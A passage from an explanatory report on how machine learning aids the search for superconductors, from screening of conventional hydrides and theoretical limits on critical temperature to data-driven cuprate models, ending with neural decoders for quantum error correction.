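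Gibson and colleagues started with 85,700 metals from two databases and made about 1.22 million new candidates by replacing elements in known crystals with their neighbours in the periodic table. The funnel for the new candidates had three stages:

1. Fast machine-learning models adjusted each structure and discarded non-metals, compounds likely to break down, and those with a predicted Tc of 5 K or less. This left 5,600 candidates without a single DFT calculation.
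2. DFT refined these structures, and a coarse calculation of the vibrations removed the dynamically unstable ones. BEE-NET then predicted Tc again, using the vibrations. The metals from the databases joined the funnel at this stage, after simpler checks.
3. The team ran the expensive calculation on the 866 compounds that remained, and 741 had a computed Tc above 5 K.

The team used a generous definition of "stable" for the 741, accepting compounds up to 0.1 or 0.2 electronvolts (eV) per atom above the hull, depending on their origin. Their average computed Tc was 11 K, and 69 of them reached 20 K or more. The team made and measured two of them.

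The funnel needed one demanding calculation for every 1,500 starting structures, but that ratio exaggerates the gain because nobody would have run the calculation on all 1.3 million. At the training set's rate of one success in ten, finding 741 superconductors would have taken about 7,500 demanding calculations. BEE-NET's funnel took 866, plus the 7,000 in the training set. The comparison is rough because the two groups covered different compounds, but it suggests that a surrogate saves little or no computation on its first search. The saving comes from reusing it. Because the early filters take only seconds per compound, Gibson and colleagues think that screening tens of millions of compounds a month is feasible.

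The team chose to waste few calculations, even though this meant missing many superconductors. In tests, 84 percent of the compounds picked by the structure-only version had critical temperatures above 5 K, but it found only 47 percent of all such compounds. This tradeoff is better suited to compiling a list of ordinary superconductors than to searching for one rare compound.

### A practical limit near 110 K

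In the 1960s and 1970s physicists believed that conventional superconductivity would not occur above 30 to 40 K. *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists* (2026) calls this limit the "BCS wall". Hydrides under pressure have since superconducted at far higher temperatures, but the record for a conventional superconductor at ambient pressure is still magnesium diboride's 39 K.

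Cerqueira and colleagues' training set fits the old belief quite well. Above 1.5 K, the number of compounds halves with roughly every 2.6 K increase in critical temperature, and only two compounds, or 0.03 percent, exceed 40 K. The highest values already depart from this curve, so extending it to 295 K means little, although it would predict essentially no compounds there.

Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), in *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure*, approached the question with calculations for more than 20,000 metals. They first asked what McMillan's formula allows if both of its inputs are as favourable as the data suggest they can be. Some compounds in the dataset have a λ of 2 or more, and a few reach an ω_log of about 1,800 K. With μ* = 0.1, the formula gives

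Tc = (1,800/1.20) × exp[ −(1.04 × 3) / (2 − 0.1 × 2.24) ] = 1,500 × exp(−1.757) ≈ 260 K

This is about −13°C, close to room temperature. But no compound in the dataset comes close to having both values. Compounds with a high ω_log usually have a low λ, and vice versa.

Much of this follows from the definitions of λ and ω_log. If all the coupling is in one narrow peak of the spectral function, with area A and frequency ω₀, then λ = 2A/ω₀ and ω_log = ω₀. To give λ = 2, a peak at 180 K needs an area of 180 K, while a peak at 1,800 K needs an area ten times as large. The best case is therefore a crystal in which one very fast type of vibration couples extremely strongly to the electrons and slower vibrations contribute little. Gao and colleagues consider such a crystal physically unattainable.

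Some compounds in their dataset have fast vibrations or a large λ, but not both. In a hypothetical compound of silver, thallium and hydrogen, pairs of hydrogen atoms vibrate at a frequency equivalent to nearly 5,400 K, but this contributes almost nothing to λ, and the computed Tc is about 12 K. Diamond-like carbon doped with boron has fast vibrations that do couple to the electrons, but λ is only 0.5 to 0.6 and Tc is 10 to 30 K. A cage of carbon and boron with chlorine inside has a λ of about 3.3 but much slower vibrations, and McMillan's formula gives a Tc of 55 K.

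The best compromises were two hydrides with the same crystal structure, Li2AgH6 and Li2AuH6. Gao and colleagues studied these with two more accurate methods, which calculate the repulsion between electrons instead of using an assumed value. The full Eliashberg calculation gave critical temperatures of 109 K for the silver compound and 116 K for the gold one, while a version of DFT adapted to superconductors gave 83 K and 91 K. They trust the Eliashberg values more because the other method may not be valid at such strong coupling. They conclude that the practical limit for conventional superconductors at ambient pressure is probably around 100 to 120 K.

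Even that may be out of reach in the laboratory. Li2AgH6 lies 0.319 eV per atom above the hull and Li2AuH6 0.172 eV, while diamond is about 0.03 eV per atom less stable than graphite. Across the dataset, compounds become less stable toward the highest predicted Tc. Gao and colleagues explain that hydrides are more stable when their charges balance and they do not conduct, so making one metallic takes energy. In the carbon compounds, boron strains the stiff diamond framework.

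The highest prediction for a compound close to the hull was about 40 K, for LiMoN2. Cerqueira and colleagues had singled out this compound because chemists had already made it. But Gao and colleagues report that its intrinsic defects destroy the superconductivity, a problem that a screen based on perfect crystals would miss. Nobody knows whether a defect-free version is possible.

### Whether the best candidates hold together

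Calculations published in 2026 cast doubt on Gao and colleagues' two best compounds. Heat and quantum effects move atoms further than the small displacements most screens test. This is especially true of hydrogen atoms, which are so light that they have no sharply defined positions even near absolute zero. A crystal that survives these motions is kinetically stable. Gao and colleagues had allowed for some of these motions, but their method assumes that each atom's average position stays fixed.

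Ding, Chen and Shi (2026), in *Kinetic instability and superconductivity in Li2AuH6 and Li2AgH6 at ambient pressure*, dropped that assumption. Their simulation treats each atom as a ring of 16 linked copies to represent its quantum spread. At 80 K, the Li2AgH6 crystal collapsed. In Li2AuH6, the lithium and gold atoms stayed in place, but the hydrogen atoms drifted away from their positions, and nearly a quarter of them paired into molecules. An ordinary simulation of Li2AuH6, without the quantum spread, had shown no instability.

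Rearranging the hydrogen removes most of the superconductivity. Li2AuH6 then has far fewer electron states at the Fermi level, its λ falls to 0.84, from 2.1 or more in earlier studies, and its Tc falls to 22 K. The longest simulation covered only six picoseconds, but a short simulation tends to make a crystal look more stable than it is, so the change in structure is strong evidence against both compounds. Gao and colleagues' limit therefore rests on two examples that probably cannot exist in the form they assumed.

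Other predictions have gone slightly above the limit. Li and colleagues, whose team includes two of the physicists behind the Gao study, placed hydrogen in a type of crystal that nobody had explored for hydride superconductors and tried every metal in it. Three of the compounds were dynamically stable, with computed critical temperatures of 84 K for PtH4, 89 K for AuH4 and 133 K for PdH4. PdH4, which has the highest critical temperature, is 0.308 eV per atom above the hull, and its hydrogen structure broke down in a simulation at 300 K.

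PtH4, which lies 0.191 eV per atom above the hull, survived for 20 picoseconds in a simulation by Li and colleagues. However, they used the ordinary kind of simulation, in which Li2AuH6 had also looked stable, and they acknowledge that it cannot rule out slower decay. *Strain-Tunable High-Tc Superconductivity in Layered R3m B2CN* (2026) mentions another recent prediction, that cubic boron nitride doped with hydrogen or lithium would have a critical temperature above 120 K.

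The table compares some of these compounds. Semenok and colleagues compiled λ and ω_log for the two materials that exist.

| Compound | Pressure | λ | ω_log | Tc | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium diboride | Ambient | 0.87 | 680 K | 39 K | Measured |
| Lanthanum hydride | 214 GPa | 2.06 | 1,340 K | 245 K | Measured |
| PtH4 | Ambient | 1.08 | 892 K | 84 K | Predicted |
| Li2AgH6 | Ambient | 3.78 | 338 K | 109 K | Predicted, then found unstable |
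| PdH4 | Ambient | 2.21 | 609 K | 133 K | Predicted, unstable at 300 K |
| Gao and colleagues' favourable case | Ambient | 2 | 1,800 K | 260 K | No known compound |

At a fixed λ, Tc rises in proportion to ω_log. For a compound like PdH4 to reach 295 K, its ω_log would have to rise from 609 K to about 1,350 K, roughly the value in lanthanum hydride, which needs two million atmospheres of pressure to remain stable.

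### Upper bounds from fundamental constants

Other physicists have tried to derive the highest possible Tc without surveying compounds. According to Gao and colleagues, three such estimates agree on 300 to 600 K at ambient pressure. *Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature* (Trachenko, Monserrat and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fastest possible vibration. The ratio of a vibration's energy to the energy of a chemical bond is roughly the square root of the electron's mass divided by the atom's. The paper takes 13.6 eV, the energy that binds the electron in a hydrogen atom, as the bond energy, and the proton's mass as the smallest possible atomic mass. 13.6 eV is equivalent to about 158,000 K, and dividing that by the square root of 1,836, the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, gives an upper limit on the vibration's energy equivalent to 3,680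 K.

They converted this frequency into a critical temperature (Tc) by multiplying it by a factor between 0.1 and 0.2, which reflects how strong the coupling can become before the crystal turns unstable. This gave 370 to 740 K. As a check, they fixed λ at 2 and had a program vary the shape of the spectral function to maximise Tc. The program shifted the coupling towards the highest frequencies and reached about 600 K.

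That is the same single-peak spectrum that Gao and colleagues consider unattainable. They also object to using the maximum frequency, because the formula depends on ω_log, and 1,800 K is already a generous value for that. Trachenko and colleagues note that the bound describes solid atomic hydrogen, which is unstable at ambient pressure, and that real materials have weaker bonds and heavier atoms, both of which lower the bound. Their result shows that the constants of nature do not rule out superconductivity above 295 K, but it does not identify a crystal that would achieve it.

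Semenok and colleagues derived a bound in a different way, by looking for the λ at which a metal stops being stable. If all vibrations have the same frequency, this happens at 3.69, where the theory gives the electrons a negative heat capacity. Beyond that point a slight difference in temperature between the electrons and the crystal would grow instead of dying away. Hydrides seem to become unstable at about half the critical strength. The resulting limits are

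Tc < 600 K/√A for stable metals, and Tc < 950 K/√A for metastable ones

where A is the atomic mass of the lightest element in the compound. With hydrogen, A is 1 and there is plenty of room. With carbon, A is 12, and the limits are 173 K and 274 K. Semenok and colleagues conclude that room-temperature superconductivity is feasible, but only in hydrogen compounds. If they are right, a search for conventional room-temperature superconductors can skip every compound without hydrogen, which would save more work than a faster surrogate.

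But these limits use vibration frequencies at 500 gigapascals, so they do not show that ambient pressure is enough. According to Semenok and colleagues, lowering the pressure on a hydride slows the vibrations and raises λ, until the crystal distorts and loses hydrogen and Tc drops abruptly. In lanthanum hydride this begins at about 138 gigapascals.

Theorists still disagree about the limit on λ. Sadovskii (2025), in *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors*, argues that the effective coupling can become very large while the metal remains stable. Simpler rules have not held up well either. By one rule of thumb, Tc cannot exceed a tenth of the Debye temperature, a standard measure of a crystal's highest vibration frequencies. Semenok and colleagues point to a hydride of lanthanum and cerium as an exception, with a Debye temperature of 1,107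 K and a Tc of 190 K, measured at 123 gigapascals.

Prasankumar and colleagues are optimistic in their 2026 road map, observing that superconductivity is almost a generic property of non-magnetic metals. Their optimism is not independent of the work on fundamental constants, because Michael Hutcheon and Chris Pickard co-wrote both papers. Prasankumar's group and Gao and colleagues agree that no physical law forbids superconductivity at room temperature, but they disagree about how likely it is that a suitable crystal exists and that chemists could make it.

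Prasankumar and colleagues agree that most predicted superconductors cannot be made, a problem they call the Prediction Challenge. They want theorists to spend less effort computing Tc and dynamic stability and more calculating which compounds will form and how. According to UC Davis's account of the road map, they imagine databases that list a recipe for each material alongside its Tc, and they want results from failed experiments to be fed back into the models. AI could help, but a model that predicts recipes needs records of both successful and failed syntheses, which DFT programs cannot supply.

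### What a dataset of known structures can rule out

If Gao and colleagues' 20,000 metals were a random sample and none reached 150 K, one could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in about 6,700 such metals do. Many exceptions could still exist, because the number of possible compounds is vast. The trade-off between λ and ω_log is better evidence than the count because its physical cause should also operate in crystals outside the sample. PdH4 is a useful test of this because its structure was new to the field. Its computed Tc of 133 K is only modestly above the 116 K that Gao and colleagues calculated for Li2AuH6, and is less than half of room temperature in kelvin.

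The sample is not random, however. Databases contain mostly known structure types with different elements substituted into them, and BEE-NET's 1.22 million new candidates were generated the same way. The crystals also tend to be small, because the calculation takes so much computing time. Cerqueira and colleagues' training set allowed at most eight atoms in the unit cell and favoured highly symmetrical crystals, while Gibson and colleagues allowed up to twelve atoms in their starting crystals. Lanthanum hydride, with eleven, exceeds the first limit but not the second. LaSc2H24, which Song and colleagues reported to superconduct at 298 K under pressure, must have at least 27 atoms in its cell, so neither screen could have included it.

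Calculations that need less computing power could extend the search to such crystals, and AI may thus make possible a search that people could not have done otherwise. Researchers are trying several approaches. *Screening phonon-mediated superconductors from static orbital Hamiltonians* (2026) proposes to screen compounds using the electronic structure of a crystal with its atoms held still. *AI-accelerated metallized σ-bonding screening for superconductor discovery* (2026) focuses on metals in which the electrons of strong σ bonds help carry the current, as in magnesium diboride.

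The standard calculation also treats every crystal as perfectly regular and usually averages the coupling over all directions. Gao and colleagues say this averaging underestimates the Tc of magnesium diboride by almost a factor of two. An error of that size could make a good superconductor look mediocre, but it would take a larger error to give a room-temperature superconductor a computed Tc of 100 K.

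The odds of a conventional superconductor at room temperature and ambient pressure therefore look well below even, though not zero. Those odds cover only the kind of pairing that McMillan's formula and the Eliashberg equations describe. *Bipolaronic High-Temperature Superconductivity from Phonon-Modulated Hopping* (2026) considers another way for vibrations to pair electrons, by forming bipolarons, which are compact objects made of two electrons and the distortion they cause in the crystal. Bipolarons can be lighter when the vibrations change how easily electrons hop between atoms than when they act on electrons sitting on single atoms. The paper traces theorists' earlier expectation that bipolarons would be too heavy to superconduct at high temperatures to this second, special case. Gao and colleagues' 20,000 calculations are not evidence against bipolaronic superconductivity at room temperature,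 because none of them allowed for it.

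## Superconductors that existing theory cannot predict

The practical limit of about 110 K applies only to conventional superconductors. Some cuprates already superconduct above it at ambient pressure, so unconventional materials may be better candidates for room-temperature superconductivity without extreme pressure. But physicists cannot reliably calculate their critical temperatures.

### Why the calculations fail

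Electric current in a cuprate flows through flat layers of copper and oxygen. In the parent compound, each copper atom in a layer has one electron that could take part in the current. The simpler versions of DFT predict that this compound is a metal, because they treat each electron as moving through the average charge of all the others. In the real material, an electron can only hop to a copper atom that already has its own, and two electrons on the same atom repel each other so strongly that every electron stays where it is. Chemists make the material superconduct by doping it, which usually means changing its composition slightly so that the layers lose some electrons and the rest have room to move.

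The Hubbard model reduces this situation to a grid of sites. Electrons hop between neighbouring sites, and two electrons on the same site cost extra energy. Each site can be empty, hold one electron with spin up or down, or hold two with opposite spins, so N sites allow 4ᴺ arrangements. An exact solution needs an amplitude for every arrangement, and there are 4.3 billion for 16 sites and about 10⁶⁰ for 100. Approximate solutions are hard to trust because several very different states have nearly the same energy. Only some of these states superconduct, and a small error can favour the wrong one.

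Nickelates, layered compounds of nickel and oxygen, present the same difficulty. Physicists looked for superconductivity in them because they resemble cuprates, and found it in 2019. Neither family has a counterpart to McMillan's formula, so a search program has no calculated critical temperature to maximise. *Machine-accelerated extraction of experimental superconducting parameters for physical insight and prediction* (Manium, Geisler and colleagues, 2026) points out that theory predicted neither the cuprates nor the iron-based superconductors, the other large family with high critical temperatures.

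### Learning from measurements instead

Lacking a formula for critical temperature, researchers train models on measured values. Most use SuperCon, a database kept by Japan's National Institute for Materials Science. In *Machine learning modeling of superconducting critical temperature* (2017), Stanev, Oses and colleagues took about 16,400 compounds from SuperCon and described each by 145 numbers computed from its chemical formula, such as the average atomic weight. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It sorted compounds it had not been trained on into those with critical temperatures above and below 10 K with about 92 percent accuracy. When predicting the critical temperature itself, it reached an R² of 0.88, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

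The records have serious gaps. *Large Language Models for Superconductor Discovery* (Itani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that SuperCon lacks crystal structures and the pressure at which each measurement was made. A model given only formulas would treat graphite and diamond as the same material. Stanev and colleagues also found recording errors when they checked a few cuprates that seemed to break a pattern in the data.

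Confirmed failures are scarce because physicists seldom publish the finding that a compound does not superconduct. Stanev and colleagues added to their data about 300 materials that Hideo Hosono's group had tested without finding superconductivity. Another 4,000 compounds in the data had no critical temperature listed, but some might superconduct at temperatures lower than anyone has tested. A model with few negative examples may learn what superconductors have in common without learning what prevents superconductivity.

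The shortage also makes accuracy a misleading measure. The random forest correctly classified 98 percent of compounds from a large crystal database, but 96.6 percent of those compounds were in the group below 10 K, so a model that placed every compound in that group would have been nearly as accurate. The forest identified about 66 percent of the compounds above 10 K, and about 74 percent of the compounds it placed in that group belonged there.

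Stanev and colleagues also trained separate models on the cuprates, the iron-based superconductors and everything else. Each model worked on its own family but had no predictive power on the others. The one trained on low-temperature materials greatly underestimated the cuprates, while the one trained on cuprates tended to overestimate the rest. "It can't invent new physics," Stanev said in Inside Science's *Artificial Intelligence Helps Hunt Down Superconductors* (2019). According to the same article, researchers took about seven years to get from the first cuprate to the one with the highest critical temperature at ambient pressure. A model of this kind could shorten that search for the next family, but only after somebody had discovered the family.

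### A predicted critical temperature of 316 K

A random forest averages values from its training data, so it can never predict a critical temperature above the highest one in that data. To try to get past this limit, *High-Tc superconductor candidates proposed by machine learning* (Lee, Hattrick-Simpers and colleagues, 2024) used ridge regression, which fits a straight-line relationship and can extend it beyond the data. For each new compound, the program picked the ten most similar superconductors in SuperCon and fitted the relationship to those ten alone.

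The highest critical temperature among the ambient-pressure measurements was 135 K. Lee and colleagues applied the method to about 153,000 compounds in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and kept those calculated to be stable or nearly so. The method predicted critical temperatures above 250 K for 64 of them, the highest being 316 K (43°C) for LiCuF4.

In tests on known superconductors, the average error was only about 5 K. A version that included high-pressure data recovered lanthanum hydride's 250 K, although the next highest value in the data was 203 K. But in almost every other test, the correct value lay within the range of the training data. The program also fitted 147 coefficients to ten examples, so many different sets of coefficients would have matched them equally well but given different predictions for a compound unlike any of the ten. To avoid negative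 temperatures, the team took the absolute value of each prediction, so a raw result of −300 K would count as 300 K. They did discard the predictions that looked least stable.

Some of the top candidates look unlikely to superconduct. The compounds in second and third place, a silver salt and a sodium platinum salt, have large band gaps, so they have no mobile electrons to form pairs. When the team removed such compounds, copper pyrophosphate (Cu2P2O7) moved up to second place, with a predicted critical temperature of 311 K. It is also an insulator, but it passed the filter because DFT often underestimates band gaps.

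Lee and colleagues knew of no experiments on LiCuF4 and suggested that chemists make and measure it. Nobody has confirmed superconductivity near the predicted temperature in LiCuF4 or any of the other 63 compounds. Any such result would have beaten the ambient-pressure record.

### Larger datasets and newer models

Language models have since made it much easier to collect measurements. Itani and colleagues used them to extract 78,203 records from the literature, covering 19,058 compositions, about 14,000 of which are not in SuperCon. They then trained several open language models to read a chemical formula as text and predict whether the compound superconducts and at what temperature.

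Before this training, the language models classified nearly everything as a superconductor. Afterwards, the best one classified 91.1 percent of compounds correctly, compared with 91.0 percent for a random forest. For critical temperature, the language models reached an R² of 0.81 from the formula alone, slightly below the 0.86 of a conventional decision-tree method. The language models therefore contributed more data but not better predictions. The 91 percent may also overstate their accuracy, because the team added magnetic compounds to the negative examples, and these are probably easier to tell from superconductors than ordinary metals are.

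The models' predictions also differ for new materials. Itani and colleagues applied the models to GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of crystals predicted to be stable. For one crystal, YZr7H30, the language models predicted critical temperatures of 115 to 145 K, while the decision-tree model predicted 43 K and a neural network 48 K. Laboratories have measured most high-temperature hydrides under enormous pressure, so the language models may have learned to associate hydrogen with high critical temperatures but not the role of pressure.

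Xu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning reveals common features of unconventional superconductors with high transition temperatures*, looked for a pattern that people could understand. They described 4,253 superconductors by their composition, structure and estimated physical properties, and had a program arrange them by similarity without giving it their critical temperatures. The cuprates and iron-based superconductors fell into the same region. Compounds in this region stand out because their elements differ strongly in electronegativity, the pull they exert on electrons, and because their average number of valence electrons per atom is intermediate. Critical temperatures are highest at about 7 to 8 valence electrons per atom. Two nickelates left out of the data also fell into this region.

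This is better evidence of a pattern across families than Stanev's models gave. The region contains 80.5 percent of the unconventional superconductors above 20 K but only 21.9 percent of all the superconductors in the dataset. However, the dataset contains only superconductors, so these figures do not show how many compounds in the region fail to superconduct. Doping is another problem because it can greatly change the critical temperature while hardly changing either feature.

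Xu and colleagues used the region as a filter, then ranked the remaining compounds with a model that predicts critical temperature. Many of the top candidates were related to the cuprates, which dominate the high-temperature data. The team then searched separately for simpler oxides and for chlorides. Among the examples they list, the highest predicted critical temperature is 31 K, for Sr2TcO4. They found no published work on superconductivity in any of the 53 chlorides.

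Manium and colleagues repeated the test of unfamiliar families with newer tools. They used a language model to extract critical temperatures, three kinds of critical magnetic field and four other measured quantities from more than 47,000 preprints. The resulting database, AutoSuperCon, has 20,354 entries for 6,793 superconductors. Where it overlaps with SuperCon, the median difference in critical temperature is 0.25 K. The worst errors had identifiable causes, such as a theoretical prediction recorded as a measurement.

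With cuprates in the training data, their model predicted the critical temperatures of other cuprates with an R² of 0.78. Without them, R² fell to −10.2, meaning the squared errors were about eleven times as large as if the model had predicted the cuprate average every time. Nine years of better models and larger datasets had not removed the limit that Stanev and colleagues found. A few measurements from a new family do help, though. When the model had the cuprates' critical temperatures but none of their critical fields, R² for predicting those fields rose from −9.0 to 0.4.

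### How the record rose from 133 K to 151 K

In 2026, Deng and colleagues broke the ambient-pressure record for critical temperature with the mercury cuprate Hg1223, a material known since 1993. They chose it because it already held the record and because pressure raises its critical temperature. They used crystal growth, diamond anvil cells, X-ray measurements and ordinary DFT calculations, but no machine learning.

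The team wanted to keep the benefit of pressure after removing it. They squeezed a crystal about a tenth of a millimetre across, cooled it, and quickly loosened the screws of the diamond anvil cell, a procedure they call a pressure quench. They then measured the crystal's resistance as it warmed. The table gives the temperature at which the resistance began to drop sharply, before and after the quench.

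| Pressure before release | Temperature at release | Tc under pressure | Tc at ambient pressure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.0 GPa | 77 K | 152 K | 139 K |
| 28.4 GPa | 4.2 K | 154 K | 147 K |
| 10.1 GPa | 4.2 K | 152 K | 147 K |
| 10.9 GPa | 4.2 K | 154 K | 149 K |
| 18.9 GPa | 4.2 K | 158 K | 151 K |

Releasing the pressure at 4.2 K preserved much more of the gain than releasing it at 77 K. The amount of pressure mattered less, because the critical temperature changes little above 10 GPa. X-rays showed the same crystal structure but broader peaks, so Deng and colleagues think strain or defects hold the material in its altered state. Heat undoes the effect. One sample's critical temperature fell from 147 K to 143 K after it warmed to room temperature. Another sample's resistance dropped at 172 K, but the team could not reproduce the drop.

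An AI system might have suggested the experiment sooner, since the material and its response to pressure were both in the literature by the end of 1993. But researchers would still have needed the technique, which the Houston group had developed on antimony, iron selenide and other materials in work published from 2020 onwards. The new record is still 144 degrees short of room temperature, and its greater value may be to theorists. Hua Zhou, a member of the team, says in Irving (2026), *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors*, that scientists can now study the material at normal pressure with widely available instruments.

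### Experiments on cuprates in autumn 2026

Theorists also need to know what limits the critical temperature of a cuprate. Above that temperature, many cuprates have fewer electron states near the Fermi level than a normal metal would, a deficit called the pseudogap. The electrons may already have formed pairs that are not yet in phase with one another. Or they may have settled into a different kind of order, such as a wave of electric charge, which may compete with superconductivity.

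Niu, Ortego Larrazabal and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalence of pseudogap and pairing energy in a cuprate high-temperature superconductor*, tested these explanations by measuring the noise in a tiny current. Science published the work in November 2026. Current arrives in separate lumps of charge, and its noise is proportional to their size, so pairs of electrons make twice as much noise as single electrons. In a cuprate, some electrons still arrive singly, which keeps the increase well below double. As the team lowered the voltage between a microscope tip and the crystal, the noise stepped up at the pseudogap energy. This match held at many places and in samples with different doping. A magnetic field, which weakens superconductivity, reduced the extra noise, as expected if pairs cause it.

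The pairing energy reached 70 thousandths of an electronvolt in some places. In the simplest form of BCS theory, twice this energy equals 3.53 times Boltzmann's constant times the critical temperature, which would therefore be about 460 K. The samples superconducted only below 58 to 91 K. The BCS ratio need not hold for cuprates, but the difference supports the team's conclusion that the pairs are strong enough and that their failure to move in step limits superconductivity.

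Niu and colleagues measured only between 0.3 and 4.2 K because their method does not work above the critical temperature. They found pairing at high energy but could not test for it at high temperature. They ruled out a competing order as the sole cause of the pseudogap, but not the possibility that pairing and another order cause it together.

Another experiment suggests a larger role for competition. Simons Foundation's *Quantum Tug-of-War Limits Higher-Temperature Superconductivity* (2026) describes superconductivity in cuprates competing with another state of matter. According to McRae's *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (2026), the results suggest that the pseudogap may not foster superconductivity. The two findings could both be right if a competing order keeps the pairs from moving in step, but neither experiment establishes whether it does.

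The structure of the crystals makes prediction harder still. For *Giant Domain Walls and Intrinsic Heterogeneity in 214 Cuprate Superconductors*, Ladbrook, Wright and Senn (2025) used X-rays to map the inside of a cuprate containing lanthanum, europium and strontium. At room temperature, walls about 150 nanometres thick separated regions with the expected structure. The atoms in the walls were arranged differently, and each wall was about 280 unit cells thick, far too many for a DFT calculation to include. When the team cooled the crystal to 100 K, most of it took on the arrangement found in the walls, with fine stripes whose structure was close to that of the original regions.

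The paper's claims are more cautious than SciTechDaily's *40 Years of Superconductor Science Just Got Turned Upside Down* (2026), which presents the findings as a challenge to four decades of assumptions. Earlier studies had already found signs of broad walls in a related cuprate. Ladbrook and colleagues also did not measure superconductivity, so its connection to the walls remains an open question. Still, if the structure varies this much within one crystal, a database that records one formula and one critical temperature leaves out something that may matter.

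### Whether AI could supply the missing theory

Neural networks can help theorists directly by solving models such as Hubbard's. A neural quantum state is a network that takes one arrangement of electrons as input and returns its amplitude, so perhaps a million adjustable numbers can replace a list of 10⁶⁰ amplitudes. A program samples arrangements, estimates the state's energy, and adjusts the network to lower it, all without laboratory data. No trial state can have less energy than the true ground state, so a lower energy is a closer estimate of the ground state's energy.

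Giuseppe Carleo and Matthias Troyer showed in 2017 that a neural network can approximate the quantum states of simple models of interacting magnetic spins. Electrons are harder to model because their wave function must change sign when two identical electrons swap places, but physicists have since built networks that obey this rule and applied them to the doped Hubbard model. The problem suits AI well by Hassabis's criteria because it has a vast number of possible solutions and a clear way to score them.

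A neural network can come very close to the lowest energy and still describe the wrong state, because a superconducting state and a striped one can have almost equal energies. The ground state also describes the material only at absolute zero, while the critical temperature depends on what happens as the material warms. And the Hubbard model leaves out most of the chemistry that distinguishes a cuprate with a critical temperature of 40 K from one at 133 K. Neural networks also face strong competition from established numerical methods, which a team including Steven White and Shiwei Zhang used in 2024 to find superconductivity alongside stripes of charge in a version of the model.

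An AI system that reasons like a theorist might do more. Such systems already handle many well-defined calculations in theoretical physics, but physicists disagree about which calculation would explain the cuprates. Some conflicting measurements may reveal how electrons pair, and others may reflect the flaws of a particular crystal. An AI system could read all the measurements and propose experiments to separate the explanations. If Niu and colleagues are right, it could also give a search program a better target than pairing strength by using superfluid density, the density of the electrons that move in step. Manium and colleagues found that critical temperatures across 382 superconductors stay below a ceiling proportional to this density.

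Any theory that AI proposes should correctly predict the critical temperatures of a superconductor family outside the data used to develop it, a test that the trained models failed. The cuprates would no longer be a fair test for a system trained on the literature, so experimenters would have to make new compounds.

A correct theory may also take a long time to become a search tool. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained conventional superconductivity in 1957, McMillan published a practical formula in 1968, and Ma's group predicted the calcium hydride only in 2012. Much of the delay was due to slow computers and inadequate DFT programs, so the next theory should become useful sooner, especially if surrogate models can replace its slowest calculations. But it might also imply that no unconventional superconductor can work at 295 K and ambient pressure.

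## AI-designed codes, decoders and algorithms for quantum computers

Better codes, decoders and algorithms can bring a useful quantum computer closer even if the qubits themselves don't improve. If one of them halves the number of qubits a calculation needs, engineers can build a machine half as large. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest machines doubled in size every two years. Halving the requirement would then save two years, and dividing it by ten would save between six and seven. AI deserves credit only for improvements that people would not have made by the same date without it.

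### How the error rate sets the size of the machine

The width of a surface-code grid is also its distance, d, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without triggering a check. If the physical error rate is below the threshold, raising d by 2 divides the logical error rate by a roughly constant factor, written Λ (lambda):

error at distance d + 2 = (error at distance d) / Λ

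For the surface code, Λ is roughly the threshold divided by the physical error rate, so better qubits raise Λ. A better decoder also raises it, because it corrects more of the errors that the same qubits produce.

Google's Willow processor had a logical error rate of 0.143 percent per round at d = 7, with Λ = 2.14. Reaching one error in a million rounds would require reducing that rate by a factor of 1,430. Each increase of two in the distance divides the rate by Λ, so nine increases reduce it by a factor of about 940 and ten by about 2,000. The grid therefore needs a distance of 27, which takes 2d² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits for each logical qubit. If Λ were 2.5, a value chosen only for illustration, eight increases would be enough. Each logical qubit would then need a distance of 23 and 1,057 physical qubits, 27 percent fewer.

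Large calculations need lower error rates. According to *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025), factoring a 2,048-bit number requires fewer than one error in ten billion operations. From the same starting point of 0.143 percent, reaching that target takes 5,201 physical qubits per logical qubit at Λ = 2.14 and 3,697 at Λ = 2.5.

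A shorter algorithm can also run on a smaller machine, because each operation can fail more often without spoiling the result. With Λ = 2.14, reducing the code distance by 6, or three steps of 2, raises the error rate by a factor of 9.8. An algorithm with a tenth as many operations can therefore use a distance about 6 smaller. Reducing the distance from 27 to 21 cuts the logical qubit from 1,457 physical qubits to 881.

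### Neural decoders

Most surface-code experiments use a decoder based on matching. An error usually changes two nearby checks, so the decoder pairs up the changed checks to find the most likely set of errors. Matching is fast, but in its basic form it ignores correlations between different kinds of error. A neural decoder learns these correlations from examples.

Google DeepMind trained AlphaQubit partly on experimental data, and the decoder used the strength of each measurement signal as well as the resulting 0 or 1. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) reports a Λ of 2.18 ± 0.09 for AlphaQubit, against 2.04 ± 0.02 for a matching decoder that accounts for some correlations. In the one-in-a-million example, the higher Λ lowers the required code distance from 29 to 27 and reduces the number of physical qubits by 13 percent, from 1,681 to 1,457. But AlphaQubit took about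 24 microseconds to process a round of checks, roughly 24 times too long for a superconducting processor.

Senior and colleagues built a faster successor, AlphaQubit 2. They trained it on many millions of simulated experiments with different code distances, error rates and durations, starting with the easier ones. For the Willow processor, they trained it further on simulations fitted to that device and then on some of the device's measurements. On the Willow data, AlphaQubit 2's error rate was comparable to the first AlphaQubit's and lower than that of Libra, a slower decoder that combines many matching solutions.

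No existing processor can be used to test a decoder at one error in ten billion, so the team used simulation. They assumed physical noise of 0.15 percent, which anticipates better hardware and gives a Λ of about 5 or more. At distance 23, AlphaQubit 2 made 7.3 errors per hundred billion rounds, far better than ordinary matching and close to Libra, which is nearly optimal. Surface code decoding therefore has little accuracy left to gain, and neural networks mainly help by reaching that accuracy faster.

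AI decoders are not yet fast enough for large superconducting machines. A compact version of AlphaQubit 2 processes a round of error correction in under a microsecond on commercial chips, but only up to code distance 11. At that distance it makes about twice as many errors as the full version, though still fewer than other decoders of that speed. The full version takes up to 100 microseconds per round, which is fast enough for neutral atoms and trapped ions because their rounds last about a millisecond.

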